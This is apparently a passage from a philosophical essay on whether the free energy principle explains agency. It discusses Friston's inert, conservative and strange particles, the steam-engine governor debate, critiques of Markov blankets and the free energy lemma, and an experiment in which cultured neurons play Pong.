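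Friston and colleagues describe a simulation in which an artificial agent looks at a picture of a face and must decide whether it is upright, inverted or rotated. They removed its preferences, so that only the expected gain in information guided its eye movements. Over eight movements, it looked at the parts of the picture that would best distinguish the three possibilities, avoided returning straight to places it had just examined, and became more confident in its answer. This shows that a system can explore sensibly by comparing expected free energies. But the researchers gave it the three hypotheses and the rule for choosing between them, so the simulation doesn't show that persisting things in general come to have such models.

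Kirchhoff and colleagues think that organisms, at least, must have them. Staying alive means keeping certain conditions within limits, and a creature that can't swim must avoid the river before it falls in. That may be true of such animals, but a bacterium might need only a simple rule, such as to keep swimming while the concentration of food is rising and otherwise change direction. Friston and colleagues give chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals) as an example of a largely reflexive response with a short time horizon. Karl Friston and Thomas Parr worked on both papers, yet the bacterium counts as adaptive in the first and looks close to a thermostat in the second.

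Julian Kiverstein, another of Kirchhoff's co-authors, and Matthew Sims have since argued that the mark of the cognitive is anticipatory regulation, in which a system acts before its condition deteriorates. A bacterium can meet this criterion more easily, if anticipation doesn't require comparing alternatives. Purposiveness could also be a matter of degree, with a system being more purposive if its generative model is "thicker", meaning that it predicts further ahead. Someone saving for retirement would then be far more purposive than a bacterium. But a weather model predicts several days ahead without having any purposes, so purposiveness can't depend only on how far ahead a system predicts.

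Bruineberg's *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’* helps explain what is missing. Suppose your shower is too hot. An honest scientist would conclude that the water is too hot, whereas you turn the tap. Bruineberg compares the brain to a crooked scientist, who keeps changing the world until it fits a favourite theory, in this case that you are alive and well. For this to work, your priors must describe a world that is good for you, which may be very different from the one you are usually in. He adds that human purposes go beyond bodily needs; for example, a philosopher may skip dinner to finish a paper. He explains this by arguing that people acquire many of their priors by taking part in social practices. The theorem about persistence can't supply such priors, as the example of the usually ill animal showed.

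Kirchhoff and colleagues also claim that the ultimate aim of adaptive active inference is to become like a Huygens pendulum, in a world so predictable that there is nothing left to decide. Their example is the sea squirt, which eats its own brain once it has attached itself to a suitable spot.

### Inert, conservative and strange particles

Friston and colleagues offer a more elaborate classification. They use "particle" for anything, of any size, that has a Markov blanket and internal states that encode beliefs about the outside. They also work with the probabilities of whole paths through time, so they no longer have to assume a steady state.

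Inert particles, unlike active ones, have no active states. Friston and colleagues claim that this distinction rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, because we could only detect inference in active particles. If the inside of a thing never affects anything outside it, as with the interior of a black hole, we can't observe whether it minimises free energy. But this argument concerns only what we can observe, and their own equations still describe the most likely internal behaviour of an inert particle as a form of Bayesian filtering. The distinction also excludes very little if van Es and Kirchhoff are right that a pebble has active states, since ordinary rocks would then be active particles.

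Friston and colleagues next distinguish dissipative particles, which are subject to random fluctuations, from conservative ones, whose fluctuations are small enough to ignore. They suggest that all large things may be conservative, because the fluctuations of their many parts average out. They then prove that for a conservative particle, the surprisal of a path equals its expected free energy. The particle's most likely path is therefore the one with the lowest expected free energy, so the particle looks as if it seeks preferred sensations and information.

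This is a problem for the distinction between mere and adaptive active inference. If a rock is a conservative particle with active states, the result applies to it too, and its most likely behaviour, lying still, minimises expected free energy. The lizard must differ from the rock in that something inside it represents several options and compares them. We would have to examine the lizard to find this out, because the theorem does not specify how a system comes to follow its most likely path.

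Friston and colleagues believe that conservative particles also solve the symmetry problem. Such a particle has negligible fluctuations while the world around it is noisy, so only the particle appears to behave purposefully. This distinguishes the two sides, but noise is a poor guide to agency. A boulder in a turbulent river meets the condition better than a bacterium, which is so small that collisions with molecules knock it off course. And if both sides are large and steady, as with two heavy pendulums, the symmetry remains. Friston and colleagues note that one can sometimes make a particle conservative by counting its sensory fluctuations as part of the environment, but then whether it qualifies depends partly on how we describe the system.

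The last type is the strange particle, a conservative particle whose active states affect its internal states only indirectly, through what the particle senses. It has to infer its own actions along with the state of the world, so its internal states encode a belief about both, q(η, a). Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish. To an observer, the fish appears to search for food. From the fish's own point of view, it is lucky to live in a world that carries it through the water and delivers food to its mouth. Its movements make this belief true, though it doesn't know that it is producing them.

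Friston and colleagues associate strange particles with agency, and say that people are strange particles. But the definition of a strange particle mainly concerns which parts of a system affect which others, and a household thermostat seems to have the right arrangement. Its switch turns on the heating, which affects its sensor only by warming the room. Friston and colleagues say that a thermostat has only a weak sort of sentience, because it has so little capacity to represent or affect anything. A person has a far richer model and looks much further ahead. But they admit to being "deliberately vague" about how far ahead a particle must look, so being a strange particle does not guarantee that a system can plan.

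### Knowing that one is acting

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, ask what the fish would need to recognise its movements as its own. The fish has beliefs about those movements and about the water, but none about the internal states that produce the movements. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa therefore add a second level of internal states, which encode beliefs about the first. They call a particle with such beliefs about beliefs metacognitive.

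In a passive metacognitive particle, the higher level gets information about the lower one only through the particle's outer boundary, and cannot act on it through active states of its own. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa give the example of a person who is surprised to find that they can no longer taste coffee, and reflects on why. In an active metacognitive particle, a further Markov blanket separates the two levels, and the higher level can change the lower level's beliefs, for example by increasing the confidence placed in one of them, which Sandved-Smith and Da Costa treat as a form of attention. The innermost level has no beliefs about itself, however many levels there are.

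On this account, a sense of agency is a joint probability distribution over the particle's lower-level internal states and its actions. Its strength is the mutual information between them, according to the particle's own beliefs. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa predict that this quantity will correlate with people's behaviour in an experiment where they work out which square they control. However, mutual information is the same in both directions, so it would be just as high for someone whose thoughts always followed their movements as for someone whose thoughts caused them. To recognise yourself as the source of an action, you seem to need a belief about whether your thoughts cause your movements or the reverse.

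Sandved-Smith and Da Costa distinguish this sense of agency from agency itself. The form of agency they ascribe to strange particles consists in having active states that depend on internal ones, and by that standard alone a pebble that gives off its own heat would have it too. But they also depart from earlier work by separating being a particle from being cognitive. A Markov blanket is enough for a thing to exist, but the thing is cognitive only if its internal states encode beliefs about the outside. A supporter could use this to deny that rocks infer anything, though a rock that warms and cools with the air may encode as much as a thermometer does. They leave the exact conditions for metacognitive particles to future work.

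In 2025, Luca Possati proposed treating the Markov blanket as a matter of degree, with a density that measures how independent the inside and the outside are. This might help with things with blurred edges, such as a candle flame. The density would not measure agency, since a sealed flask can have a cleaner boundary than a bacterium.

### Where the lines fall

van Es and Kirchhoff take a different approach and borrow a condition from enactivism, a school of thought that explains mind through the way living things maintain themselves. They require the processes that make up a system to sustain one another, and to stop if the others no longer support them. A cell meets this condition. A river carries pebbles along and they grind against each other, but the grinding does nothing to keep the river flowing. Kirchhoff's earlier paper had said that any system with a Markov blanket generates itself,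 which the pebble seems to refute. van Es and Kirchhoff hope to express the new condition in terms of Markov blankets, but the condition itself comes from outside the free energy principle.

The table applies each distinction to four cases. Friston and colleagues do not discuss rocks or pendulums, so those entries follow from their definitions.

| Distinction | Rock | Pendulum | Bacterium | Person | Basis of the distinction |
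|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere or adaptive inference | Mere | Mere | Adaptive for Kirchhoff and colleagues, but disputable | Adaptive | Added: a model of possible futures |
| Inert or active | Active, if releasing heat counts | Active | Active | Active | Whether the blanket has active states |
| Dissipative or conservative | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative only roughly | Conservative | An assumption about noise |
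| Ordinary or strange | Probably ordinary | Unclear | Depends on its internal connections | Strange | Added: actions hidden from internal states |
| Metacognitive or not | No | No | Presumably not | Yes | Added: beliefs about beliefs |
| Mutually sustaining processes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Added: a condition from enactivism |

The two distinctions that use only the blanket and the level of noise group the rock with the person. The others separate them, but not all by the same property. The simulated agent that looked at faces could compare possible futures but did nothing to keep itself in existence, while a bacterium does keep itself in existence and may never compare futures. So there may be no single scale of agency from the rock through the bacterium to the person, and anyone who calls all of them agents needs to say whether planning or self-maintenance makes one more of an agent than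 another.

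## Does a steam-engine governor have beliefs and goals?

A steam-engine governor keeps an engine running at a fairly steady speed. It neither plans ahead nor keeps itself in existence, but it is easy to slip into saying that it "wants" a steady speed. Philosophers have argued about the device for about thirty years. It is a good test case because engineers know everything that happens inside it, so any remaining disagreement about its beliefs and goals must be about what those words mean and when we should use them.

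### Control without calculation

The governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms, which hang from a vertical spindle that the engine turns through gears. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve. As the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again. In a well-proportioned machine these swings die away, and the arms settle at a steady angle.

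One equation describes how the engine responds to the arms:

J × dv/dt = k cos θ − L

Here v is the engine's speed, θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, and L is the load, the resistance of the machinery the engine drives. J measures how hard it is to change the flywheel's speed, and k relates the position of the arms to the force of the steam. Raising the arms makes cos θ smaller, which reduces the drive. The speed stops changing when k cos θ equals L.

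Even with a governor, an engine runs more slowly under a heavier load. The heavier load needs more steam, but the valve lets in more steam only if the governor's arms hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. In the standard simplified equations, the steady speed is proportional to 1/√L, where L is the load, so an engine with a 10% heavier load settles at a speed about 5% lower. The speed also depends on the gears and the length of the arms, and no single part of the governor records the speed that the mill owner wants.

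In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to challenge the view that thinking is a kind of computation. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with a target, calculate how far to turn the valve, turn it, and start again. The centrifugal governor does the same job without these separate steps, because its arms and the engine affect each other continuously. Van Gelder thought that minds might work more like governors than like computers, though he wasn't claiming that governors have minds. If minds do work this way, we could explain them with equations for how quantities change together, without mentioning internal representations.

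William Bechtel replied that the governor does contain a representation, because the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed. The angle does carry information about the speed, much as the mercury in a thermometer does about temperature. But calling it a representation adds little to the equations, which already describe what moves the arms and how the arms move the valve.

### An illustration with two descriptions

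We can see what free energy adds by working through a made-up case, which ignores the load and the swinging of the arms. Suppose the governor's target is 100 revolutions per minute (rpm), and we describe it as having a model in which the speeds it senses follow a bell curve centred on 100. If s is the speed it senses, then its free energy, leaving out a constant, is

F = ½π(s − 100)²

In this formula π is the precision, which is one divided by the variance, not 3.14. A precision of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 rpm. At 110 rpm, F is 0.5. If the valve closes until the speed is 102 rpm, F falls to 0.02. The governor lowers its free energy by acting, as the lizard did by moving to a sunny rock.

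To predict how quickly this happens, we can assume that the governor reduces F faster where F is steeper:

ds/dt = −c × π × (s − 100)

If c is 50, an engine running at 110 rpm begins to slow by 5 rpm per second and reaches 102 rpm after 3.2 seconds.

An engineer who had never heard of free energy would say that the governor is set to 100 rpm, and would write

ds/dt = −K × (s − 100)

She could measure K and find that it is 0.5 per second. Since c × π is also 0.5, the two equations are the same, so "the governor expects 100 rpm" and "the governor is set to 100 rpm" predict the same motion.

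The free energy description also distinguishes between governors that move in the same way. If we double the precision and halve c, the governor counts as twice as confident in its expectation and half as quick to act on it, but the engine behaves as before. Someone watching the engine could work out K, but not how confident the governor was, and it is hard to see what fact about the governor could settle that.

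### The governor as active inference

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, do the same thing with the real equations. In their version, the governor senses the angle of its own arms and acts by opening or closing the valve. We would normally say that a governor controls the engine's speed, whereas theirs controls the angle it senses. They point out that the two are equivalent, because each steady speed has its own angle.

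Their generative model has two lines:

θ = x + z

dx/dt = −α(x − θ₀) + w

Here x is the hidden state of the engine, z is noise in the sensation, and w is uncertainty about how the engine behaves. The second line treats the engine as tending to return to the state that produces the arm angle θ₀, at a rate that depends on α. If μ is the governor's estimate of x, and μ′ its estimate of how fast x is changing, then the free energy is approximately

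F ≈ ½[πz(θ − μ)² + πw(μ′ + α(μ − θ₀))²]

again leaving out a constant. Each term is a squared prediction error multiplied by a precision. The term with πz is large when the arms are far from where the estimate implies, and the term with πw is large when the estimate conflicts with the model of the engine. Perception reduces F by changing μ, while action reduces it by changing θ.

Baltieri and colleagues need two simplifications to recover the usual equation for the engine. They first make α very large, so that the term with πw dominates and μ moves to θ₀ almost at once. They then choose the other constants, setting πz equal to k/J and the effect of action on the arms equal to sin θ₀. The equation for the action, a, becomes

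da/dt = −(k/J) × sin θ₀ × (θ − θ₀)

This has the same form as the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes when the arms are near their steady angle. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the constants to obtain this match. They use sin θ₀ "for convenience", since any positive number would keep the feedback working. So they have shown that we can describe the governor as an active inference agent, but they haven't found any inference inside it.

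The simplifications leave very little that resembles a belief. When the lizard's sensor read "cold", the lizard became less confident that it was somewhere warm. The governor's estimate never responds to evidence, and stays at θ₀ even while the engine is racing. Like a setting, it only determines which way the valve moves.

The other quantities are just as odd if we take them literally. The governor's confidence in its senses, πz, depends on J, which is a property of the engine's flywheel. Fitting a heavier flywheel would make the governor trust its senses less, even though the governor itself hadn't changed. The angle it expects, θ₀, changes with the load, and the model implies that the governor expects the arms to settle wherever they end up settling. When the mill starts another loom, θ₀ moves to the angle at which the arms are going to settle, even though the governor can register the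 load only through the arms.

Baltieri and colleagues add that we could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. This is the symmetry problem again, in a machine where we can see both sides of the boundary. They suggest that an account of agency based on an asymmetry between agent and environment might solve it, but they don't develop one.

They conclude that it would be a category mistake to look for the generative model inside the governor. The terms z and w express an observer's uncertainty, and α is the observer's assumption. They compare the case to Coulomb's law, which we can use to calculate the force between two electrons. It would be strange to say that an electron measures its distance from the other and does the calculation itself. Treating our own uncertainty as a feature of the object is what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection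 fallacy.

### Realists and instrumentalists

A realist would say "the governor expects 100 rpm" is true only if something in the governor really is an expectation, while an instrumentalist would accept the sentence if it helps an observer predict the governor, whatever is inside. Baltieri and colleagues are instrumentalists about generative models. They think it is misleading to treat such models as internal representations, in living things as well as in governors.

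The governor's behavior alone doesn't show that it has an expectation about the engine's speed. Suppose a woman watches a dial and works the valve by hand to keep the engine near 100 rpm. She might move the valve exactly as the governor does. But if the dial stuck, she could listen to the engine, and if the valve jammed, she could damp down the fire. Her expectation combines with other things she knows, so it helps explain what she would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. We couldn't predict any of this from the description "She is set to 100 rpm." The governor has no other knowledge or methods to draw on, so saying that it has an expectation doesn't help us predict anything else about it.

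The same choice between readings arises for the boundary around an agent. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that supporters of the free energy principle have used the term "Markov blanket" for two things. A Pearl blanket, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model, while a Friston blanket is a real boundary between a system and its surroundings.

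Their example of a Pearl blanket involves a burglar alarm. It goes off when a burglar or the neighbour's cat moves around your house, and a power surge can also set it off. Your neighbour John has promised to phone if he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. The blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus, because once you know about both, learning about the cat doesn't help you predict whether he will phone.

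The alarm and the tinnitus clearly don't form a physical boundary around a phone call. The blanket also depends on what we include in the model. Bruineberg and colleagues note that if we added the neighbours' phone batteries, John's battery would become part of the blanket, though nothing in the neighbourhood had changed.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bruineberg and colleagues also describe a doctor testing a patient's knee-jerk reflex. The hammer's tap makes neurons in the patient's spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. Commands from the brain can affect the same neurons. If we treat the brain's command as the internal state, its Markov blanket includes the hammer, because the hammer and the command are two causes of the same effect. But the hammer is in the doctor's hand, not at the boundary between the patient and the world. So a statistically correct Markov blanket can still put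 a system's boundary in the wrong place.

Bruineberg and colleagues object to using the success of Pearl blankets in statistics as support for Friston blankets, not to either kind of blanket in itself. A scientist who uses a model to work out the state of an engine performs inference with a model. If the governor itself infers the engine's state, the inference takes place within the model. The claim that the governor does this needs evidence that the parts of the model correspond to parts of the machine.

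### The dilemma

If supporters of the free-energy principle are instrumentalists, they must accept that a tool is an agent only for an observer who finds the model useful. An engineer who prefers the ordinary equations can predict the governor just as well without mentioning agents, so the governor would be an agent for some observers and not for others. This position is consistent and resembles Daniel Dennett's view of belief and desire, but it conflicts with many supporters' aim of saying where organisms and minds really end.

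Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff note that supporters have used the free-energy principle to explain how all organisms resist disorder. If the principle were only a convenient way of describing organisms, it would not by itself explain how they do that.

Realism is more ambitious, but it needs assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply. Even if the proofs are sound, which critics dispute, they describe a mathematical structure, and we still have to say which physical things have that structure. Statisticians usually choose the model that accounts for their data most simply, and the choice of model determines the blanket. So a realist must already have a good reason for dividing the world in one way before the blanket can mark a boundary in it. Bruineberg and colleagues quote supporters who say they let biological systems "carve out their own boundaries" but later in the same paper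 speak of placing a blanket around *Homo sapiens*.

Some realists count only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy, but Baltieri and colleagues have shown that the governor meets this condition too. Other researchers have modelled the Earth's climate and enzyme reactions in a similar way. A realist could accept that governors and planets have minds, but Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that many people would agree.

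In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston writes that systems which gather evidence for their own existence may behave in a way that "looks as if" they are making simplifying approximations. This sounds like instrumentalism, but he and his colleagues claim more when they appeal to the match with a Bayesian filter. Such a match isn't enough to support the stronger claim, because the governor also follows an equation for inference once we choose suitable constants.

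### Being a model and having one

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) give the most sympathetic reply to the dilemma in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. They accept that people have drawn conclusions about real boundaries from a statistical tool, but they think Bruineberg and colleagues make the division too sharp. A scientist can begin with a merely useful model and add detail until she can use it to make specific claims about causes. For a cell, she might add the processes by which it produces its own membrane. On this view, the extra assumptions are part of the explanation, and the blanket still contributes by specifying where the boundary is.

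Science does sometimes develop in this way. Genes began as a means of keeping track of inheritance, and biologists later found the molecules responsible. But biologists needed evidence about what was inside cells to justify realism about genes, and better ways of tracking inheritance would not have been enough. Seth and colleagues' reply gives realists a reasonable research programme, but realists must still find such evidence in each case. For the cell, much of the evidence would concern self-production, which many governors and pebbles with Markov blankets lack.

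Seth and colleagues also distinguish being a model from having one. They say a governor is a model of its environment from the point of view of an outside observer, whereas brains are better described as having models, which they use to make predictions. They think this distinction also comes in degrees. We can be justified in saying a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions.

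Some research on brains meets this standard. Bruineberg and colleagues describe a study of how people move their eyes to explore a scene, in which researchers compared several generative models that the brain might be using. The models made different predictions about brain activity and eye movements, so recordings of both could help decide between them. The active inference model of the governor, by contrast, was built to reproduce an equation that engineers already had. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, Baltieri and colleagues ask what we could gain from describing the engine and governor in terms of perception and action. We seem to gain nothing from it if the aim is to understand governors.

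Baltieri and colleagues see a different benefit in active inference, which they think could give control theory, neuroscience and psychology a common mathematical language for comparing a governor with an animal. In *Nothing but a useful tool?*, Colombo (2022) also defends instrumentalism as an interesting position, and considers it more contentious than Bruineberg and colleagues suggest. One reason to agree is that usefulness isn't arbitrary. If talking about expectations helps us predict the woman at the valve but not the governor, that is a fact about how they differ, even if we remain neutral about what is in her head.

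*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), another commentary on the same debate, suggests looking for such a difference in the distinction between learning by observation and learning by intervention. To learn from its own interventions, a system must represent the boundary between itself and the world, so that it can tell which changes it has caused. The governor can't do this, because its arms sink both when the load increases and when the valve has just closed, and it has no way to tell these cases apart.

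An engineer could improve on the governor with an electronic controller that stores a model of the engine, predicts what each valve movement will do, and attributes any remaining change in speed to the load. Its beliefs about the load would correspond to numbers in its memory, which the engineer could read and alter to see whether the controller behaved differently. A realist could point to those numbers, and Seth and colleagues could reasonably say that the controller has a model. But its goal of 100 rpm would still come from the mill owner.

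## Do the mathematics and the experiments support the free energy account?

Baltieri and colleagues chose constants so that an equation for inference would match the governor, a machine that engineers already understood. Supporters of the free energy principle make a more general claim, that anything with a Markov blanket will look as if it infers its surroundings. This claim is mathematical, so a counterexample could refute it without an experiment. Lancelot Da Costa, one of Friston's main collaborators, recalls in his thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), that when he first worked on the principle it was "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous foundations.

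### Why memory breaks a Markov blanket

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, went through Friston's 2013 argument step by step. They found that he and his colleagues had defined a Markov blanket in two ways without showing how the definitions were related. Neither definition implies the other. The first requires that the inside and the outside affect each other only through the blanket. The second is statistical and requires that, once we know the present state of the blanket, learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside.

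Suppose a cat watches a mouse run behind a sofa. The mouse affects the cat's brain only through the cat's eyes. A moment later the eyes register only the sofa, but the brain still carries information about where the mouse went. Someone who knew only the present state of the cat's eyes and muscles could learn more about the mouse by examining the cat's brain. So the cat meets the definition in terms of influence but fails the statistical one because it remembers where the mouse went.

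Biehl and colleagues prove the point with four variables, one each for the external, sensory, active and internal states. Each variable drifts back towards zero, and when it is high it pushes down the variables it influences, with a strength of 2/3. The external and internal variables never influence each other directly, but a correlation of about 0.15 remains between them when we know both blanket variables. In another of their examples, the internal and external states influence each other directly, but the effects happen to cancel, so the two are independent given the blanket.

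### A belief that ignores the evidence

The central step in Friston's 2013 paper was the free energy lemma, which states that we can rewrite the motion of a system's internal and active states as a descent on free energy. From this he concluded that the belief q that the internal states encode must equal the correct posterior. Biehl and colleagues show that the lemma can fail, and that the conclusion doesn't follow even where the lemma holds.

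The lemma can fail when the active state a influences the external state, while the internal state is connected to nothing and fluctuates at random. In Biehl and colleagues' version, the most likely external state is a/4. A belief that depends only on the internal state doesn't vary with a, so its divergence from the posterior changes whenever a does. The lemma requires this divergence not to change with a, so there is no suitable belief. Few people would call this odd system a thing, but it met the stated conditions.

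The second problem needs only one short equation. Biehl and colleagues arrange the four variables in a chain, in which each variable pulls its neighbours towards its own value with a strength of 1/2. Given the sensory state s, the external state follows a bell curve with its centre at s/2 and a variance of 1. Now let the system's "belief" be a bell curve of the same width that always has its centre at μ, whatever happens. The divergence between this belief and the posterior is

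KL = ½(μ − s/2)²

If μ is 0, the divergence is zero when s is 0, 2 nats when s is 4 and 12.5 nats when s is 10, and it has no upper limit. The lemma still holds for this belief, because the divergence doesn't depend on the active or internal states and so has no slope in those directions. The slope can be zero whatever the size of the divergence, so a zero slope doesn't establish what Friston inferred from it, that the divergence is at its minimum and that this minimum is zero. A belief that never responds to evidence, like the governor's estimate of the engine, satisfies the equations as well as a correct one does.

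In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied that some of these observations "are correct and none confound" the principle. They said that the principle applies only when a system meets both definitions, because the pattern of influences itself makes the inside and outside independent given the blanket. They admitted that early versions had not made this explicit, and called much of the critique "completely understandable" for that reason.

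The reply repairs the argument by restricting it to fewer systems. It also relies on a newer account of belief, which assigns each belief to the most likely internal state for a given blanket state, rather than to the system's actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that this is a different proposal and that their counterexamples don't apply to it, but they doubt that it still locates the beliefs inside the system.

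We can see why with a thermometer, if we treat the glass as the blanket and the mercury as the inside. For each temperature of the glass, the mercury has a most likely height, though its actual height may differ. Anyone who knows the temperature of the glass can work out the most likely height, so that height adds no information about the room. It is then unclear why we should credit the belief to the mercury and not to the glass. This matters for agency because we wanted an agent's internal beliefs to help explain what it does.

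### How many systems qualify?

If the principle covers only systems of a certain kind, its claim to apply to everything that persists depends on how common they are. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, looked for an answer in the simplest systems that could qualify, where they could calculate everything exactly or to a good approximation:

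dz/dt = −(z − ρ) + C(z − ρ) + ω

Here z lists all the variables, ρ lists their resting values, C specifies how strongly they influence one another, and ω is random noise. Each variable drifts back to its resting value while the others weakly influence it.

They first asked when such a system has a statistical Markov blanket. With one variable of each kind, the dependence that remains between inside and outside is roughly proportional to

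C_ys C_xs + C_ya C_xa

where C_ys is the strength with which the sensory state s influences the external state y, C_xs is the strength with which it influences the internal state x, and the other two terms do the same for the active state a. The sum is zero only if the influences are absent or happen to cancel. If every influence has a strength of 0.1, though, the remaining correlation is only about 0.005, so a supporter could fairly answer that the system almost has a blanket. That answer is weaker for an animal that depends heavily on its surroundings, since the approximation gets worse as the influences grow.

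The second requirement concerns Q, the part of the flow that moves a system among states of equal surprisal. To derive the result about free energy, Friston had to assume that this circulation doesn't link the external, sensory, active and internal states with one another. Aguilera and colleagues found that, to a first approximation, this requires neighbouring states to influence each other equally strongly. A lizard's temperature sensor doesn't meet this condition, because the sun warms the sensor but isn't affected by it. In their 2020 reply, Friston and colleagues relaxed the assumption to allow this kind of imbalance between the world and the senses. But the relaxed version still rules out circulation between the senses and the active states, and Aguilera and colleagues could not see how it leads a system to minimise free energy.

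These symmetrical systems are especially poor models of agents. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, whose definition of minimal agency excludes thermostats, require asymmetry between an agent and its environment. Biehl and colleagues similarly question whether "sensory" and "active" are still the right names under one set of conditions in the newer papers. Under those conditions, the variables form a chain in which sensory states don't directly affect internal states and active states don't directly affect external ones. Friston and colleagues think such chains may be common, for example in simple cells.

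Aguilera and colleagues studied only linear systems with weak influences, so they have not shown that the conditions are rare among all systems. They expect stronger and more complicated influences to make the conditions even harder to meet, but did not test this. Their results still shift the burden of proof, because Friston had suggested that suitable blankets were almost inevitable, and they are exceptional in this large and ordinary class of systems.

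### The average direction of travel

Aguilera and colleagues regard another problem as more important. The theorem about free energy describes a system's average flow, which is the average rate at which its state changes when the blanket is in a given state. Supporters often go on to talk about how the system behaves, and the two can come apart. Take an external variable y and a blanket variable b:

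dy/dt = −y + 1.2b + noise

db/dt = −y − b + noise

Left to itself, this system spirals in towards the point where both variables are zero. When b equals 1, the most likely value of y is about 0.05, and y is rising on average by about 1.15 per unit of time. But b soon falls, and y comes back down. The average flow is correct for the moment when b equals 1, but using it alone to predict y would wrongly suggest that y runs away from zero, because it treats b as fixed.

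In simulations with six variables, Aguilera and colleagues compared the most likely external state with a variable that strictly followed the average flow. The second variable soon drifted randomly away from the first, even with very little noise. In the weakly coupled systems that met the strict symmetry requirement, the average flow was roughly zero, although the most likely state kept changing. To a first approximation, they found that the two agreed only in a system without noise whose agent observes its environment and never affects it, which is a poor basis for an account of agency.

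Some supporters say that inference appears only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that the members of a population maximise their fitness on average, which tells us little about what any one animal will do, because that depends on its own history.

In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but argue that the critics misread the relation between surprisal and free energy. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) calls the critics' derivations "largely correct" and agrees that the version based on states is wrong for certain simple systems. He denies that this is fatal to the principle and conjectures that a version based on paths would restore its explanatory power.

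### Paths in place of states

The path-based version is the one that sorts particles into inert, conservative and strange. Leaving out a constant, the surprisal of a path at each moment is

(dx/dt − f(x))² / 4Γ

for a single variable, where dx/dt is how fast the state is actually changing, f(x) is its usual rate of change from that state, and Γ is the size of the random fluctuations. A path has low surprisal if the system keeps doing what it would do without noise.

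Friston and colleagues no longer need a steady state. This answers the complaint that no organism has one, since organisms grow, age and die, and it removes the need for special assumptions about Q. They still assume that the inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket, that the fluctuations follow a bell curve and don't depend on the state, and that the rule f stays the same over the period in question.

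Using paths also solves the problem with the cat. If we know everything the cat's eyes registered and its muscles did over the past minute, its memory of the mouse adds no information about the mouse. The definition in terms of influence now leads to statistical independence, provided that the inside and outside started out independent and their fluctuations are unrelated. This answers the first of Biehl and colleagues' objections, but it only partly solves the problem about averages, because only conservative particles reliably follow their most likely paths.

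The new version also loses the link to persistence, which was the original argument's starting point. The steady state made persistence precise, and without it the mathematics applies even to things that don't persist. A cup of coffee usually cools, so the path on which it goes cold has the lowest surprisal. Friston and colleagues say we can interpret such paths as a system's "preferred trajectories", and in this sense the coffee prefers to go cold and a snowball in the sun prefers to melt. If these count as preferences, they have nothing to do with keeping oneself in existence, which was supposed to link persistence to agency.

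### What could count against the principle?

Mel Andrews, a philosopher of science, argues in *The Math is not the Territory* (2021) that both sides have misunderstood what kind of thing the free energy principle is. On Andrews's view, it is a formal framework that makes no claim about the world until someone specifies which parts of it represent which parts of a real system. Similarly, if an equation fails to describe how a rabbit population grows, we reject the equation, not the calculus used to write it.

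Friston and colleagues say something similar in their reply to Biehl and colleagues. They write that the principle on its own is "just a theoretical exercise", and that things get more interesting when a researcher writes down a generative model and uses it to build or simulate a system. Biehl and colleagues note that their criticisms don't affect this kind of research, which assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy. So a neuroscientist can use active inference to model eye movements even if the general theorem is false, and her success would not show that the theorem is true.

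No observation could refute the free energy principle, as Friston accepts. That would be harmless if supporters treated it only as a method, but Aguilera and colleagues observe that theories about neurons, plants and bacteria draw much of their support from the idea that a principle underlies them. The mathematics behind the principle can still be wrong. Biehl and colleagues refuted the 2013 lemma with a few matrices, and supporters changed the theory.

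### Neurons and a game of Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiment, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. They grew cortical neurons, some from mice and some from human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes. The chip connected the cells to a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Electrical pulses in one region of the culture indicated where the ball was, and the activity of cells in other regions moved the paddle up or down.

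When the paddle hit the ball in Pong, Kagan and colleagues gave the cultured neurons a brief, predictable burst of stimulation. When it missed, they stimulated the cells for several seconds at random places and times. They reasoned that if neurons act to make their input more predictable, the cultures should miss less often over time, even without a reward such as food.

Within about five minutes of play, the cultures began to keep the ball going longer. Kagan and colleagues did not see this improvement in their controls, which included a dish without cells and cultures that moved the paddle without receiving information about the ball. In further experiments, they left out the stimulation after hits and misses and found that the improvement depended on this feedback. The effect was statistical, and the cultures still missed often.

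The title drew more criticism than the data. Kagan and colleagues used "sentience" to mean responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected that the experiment didn't justify such language. Most people use "sentient" to mean able to feel, and the experiment provides no evidence either way about whether the cultures felt anything. "Learn" is easier to defend if it means only that performance improves with experience, and Kagan and colleagues wrote of "apparent learning".

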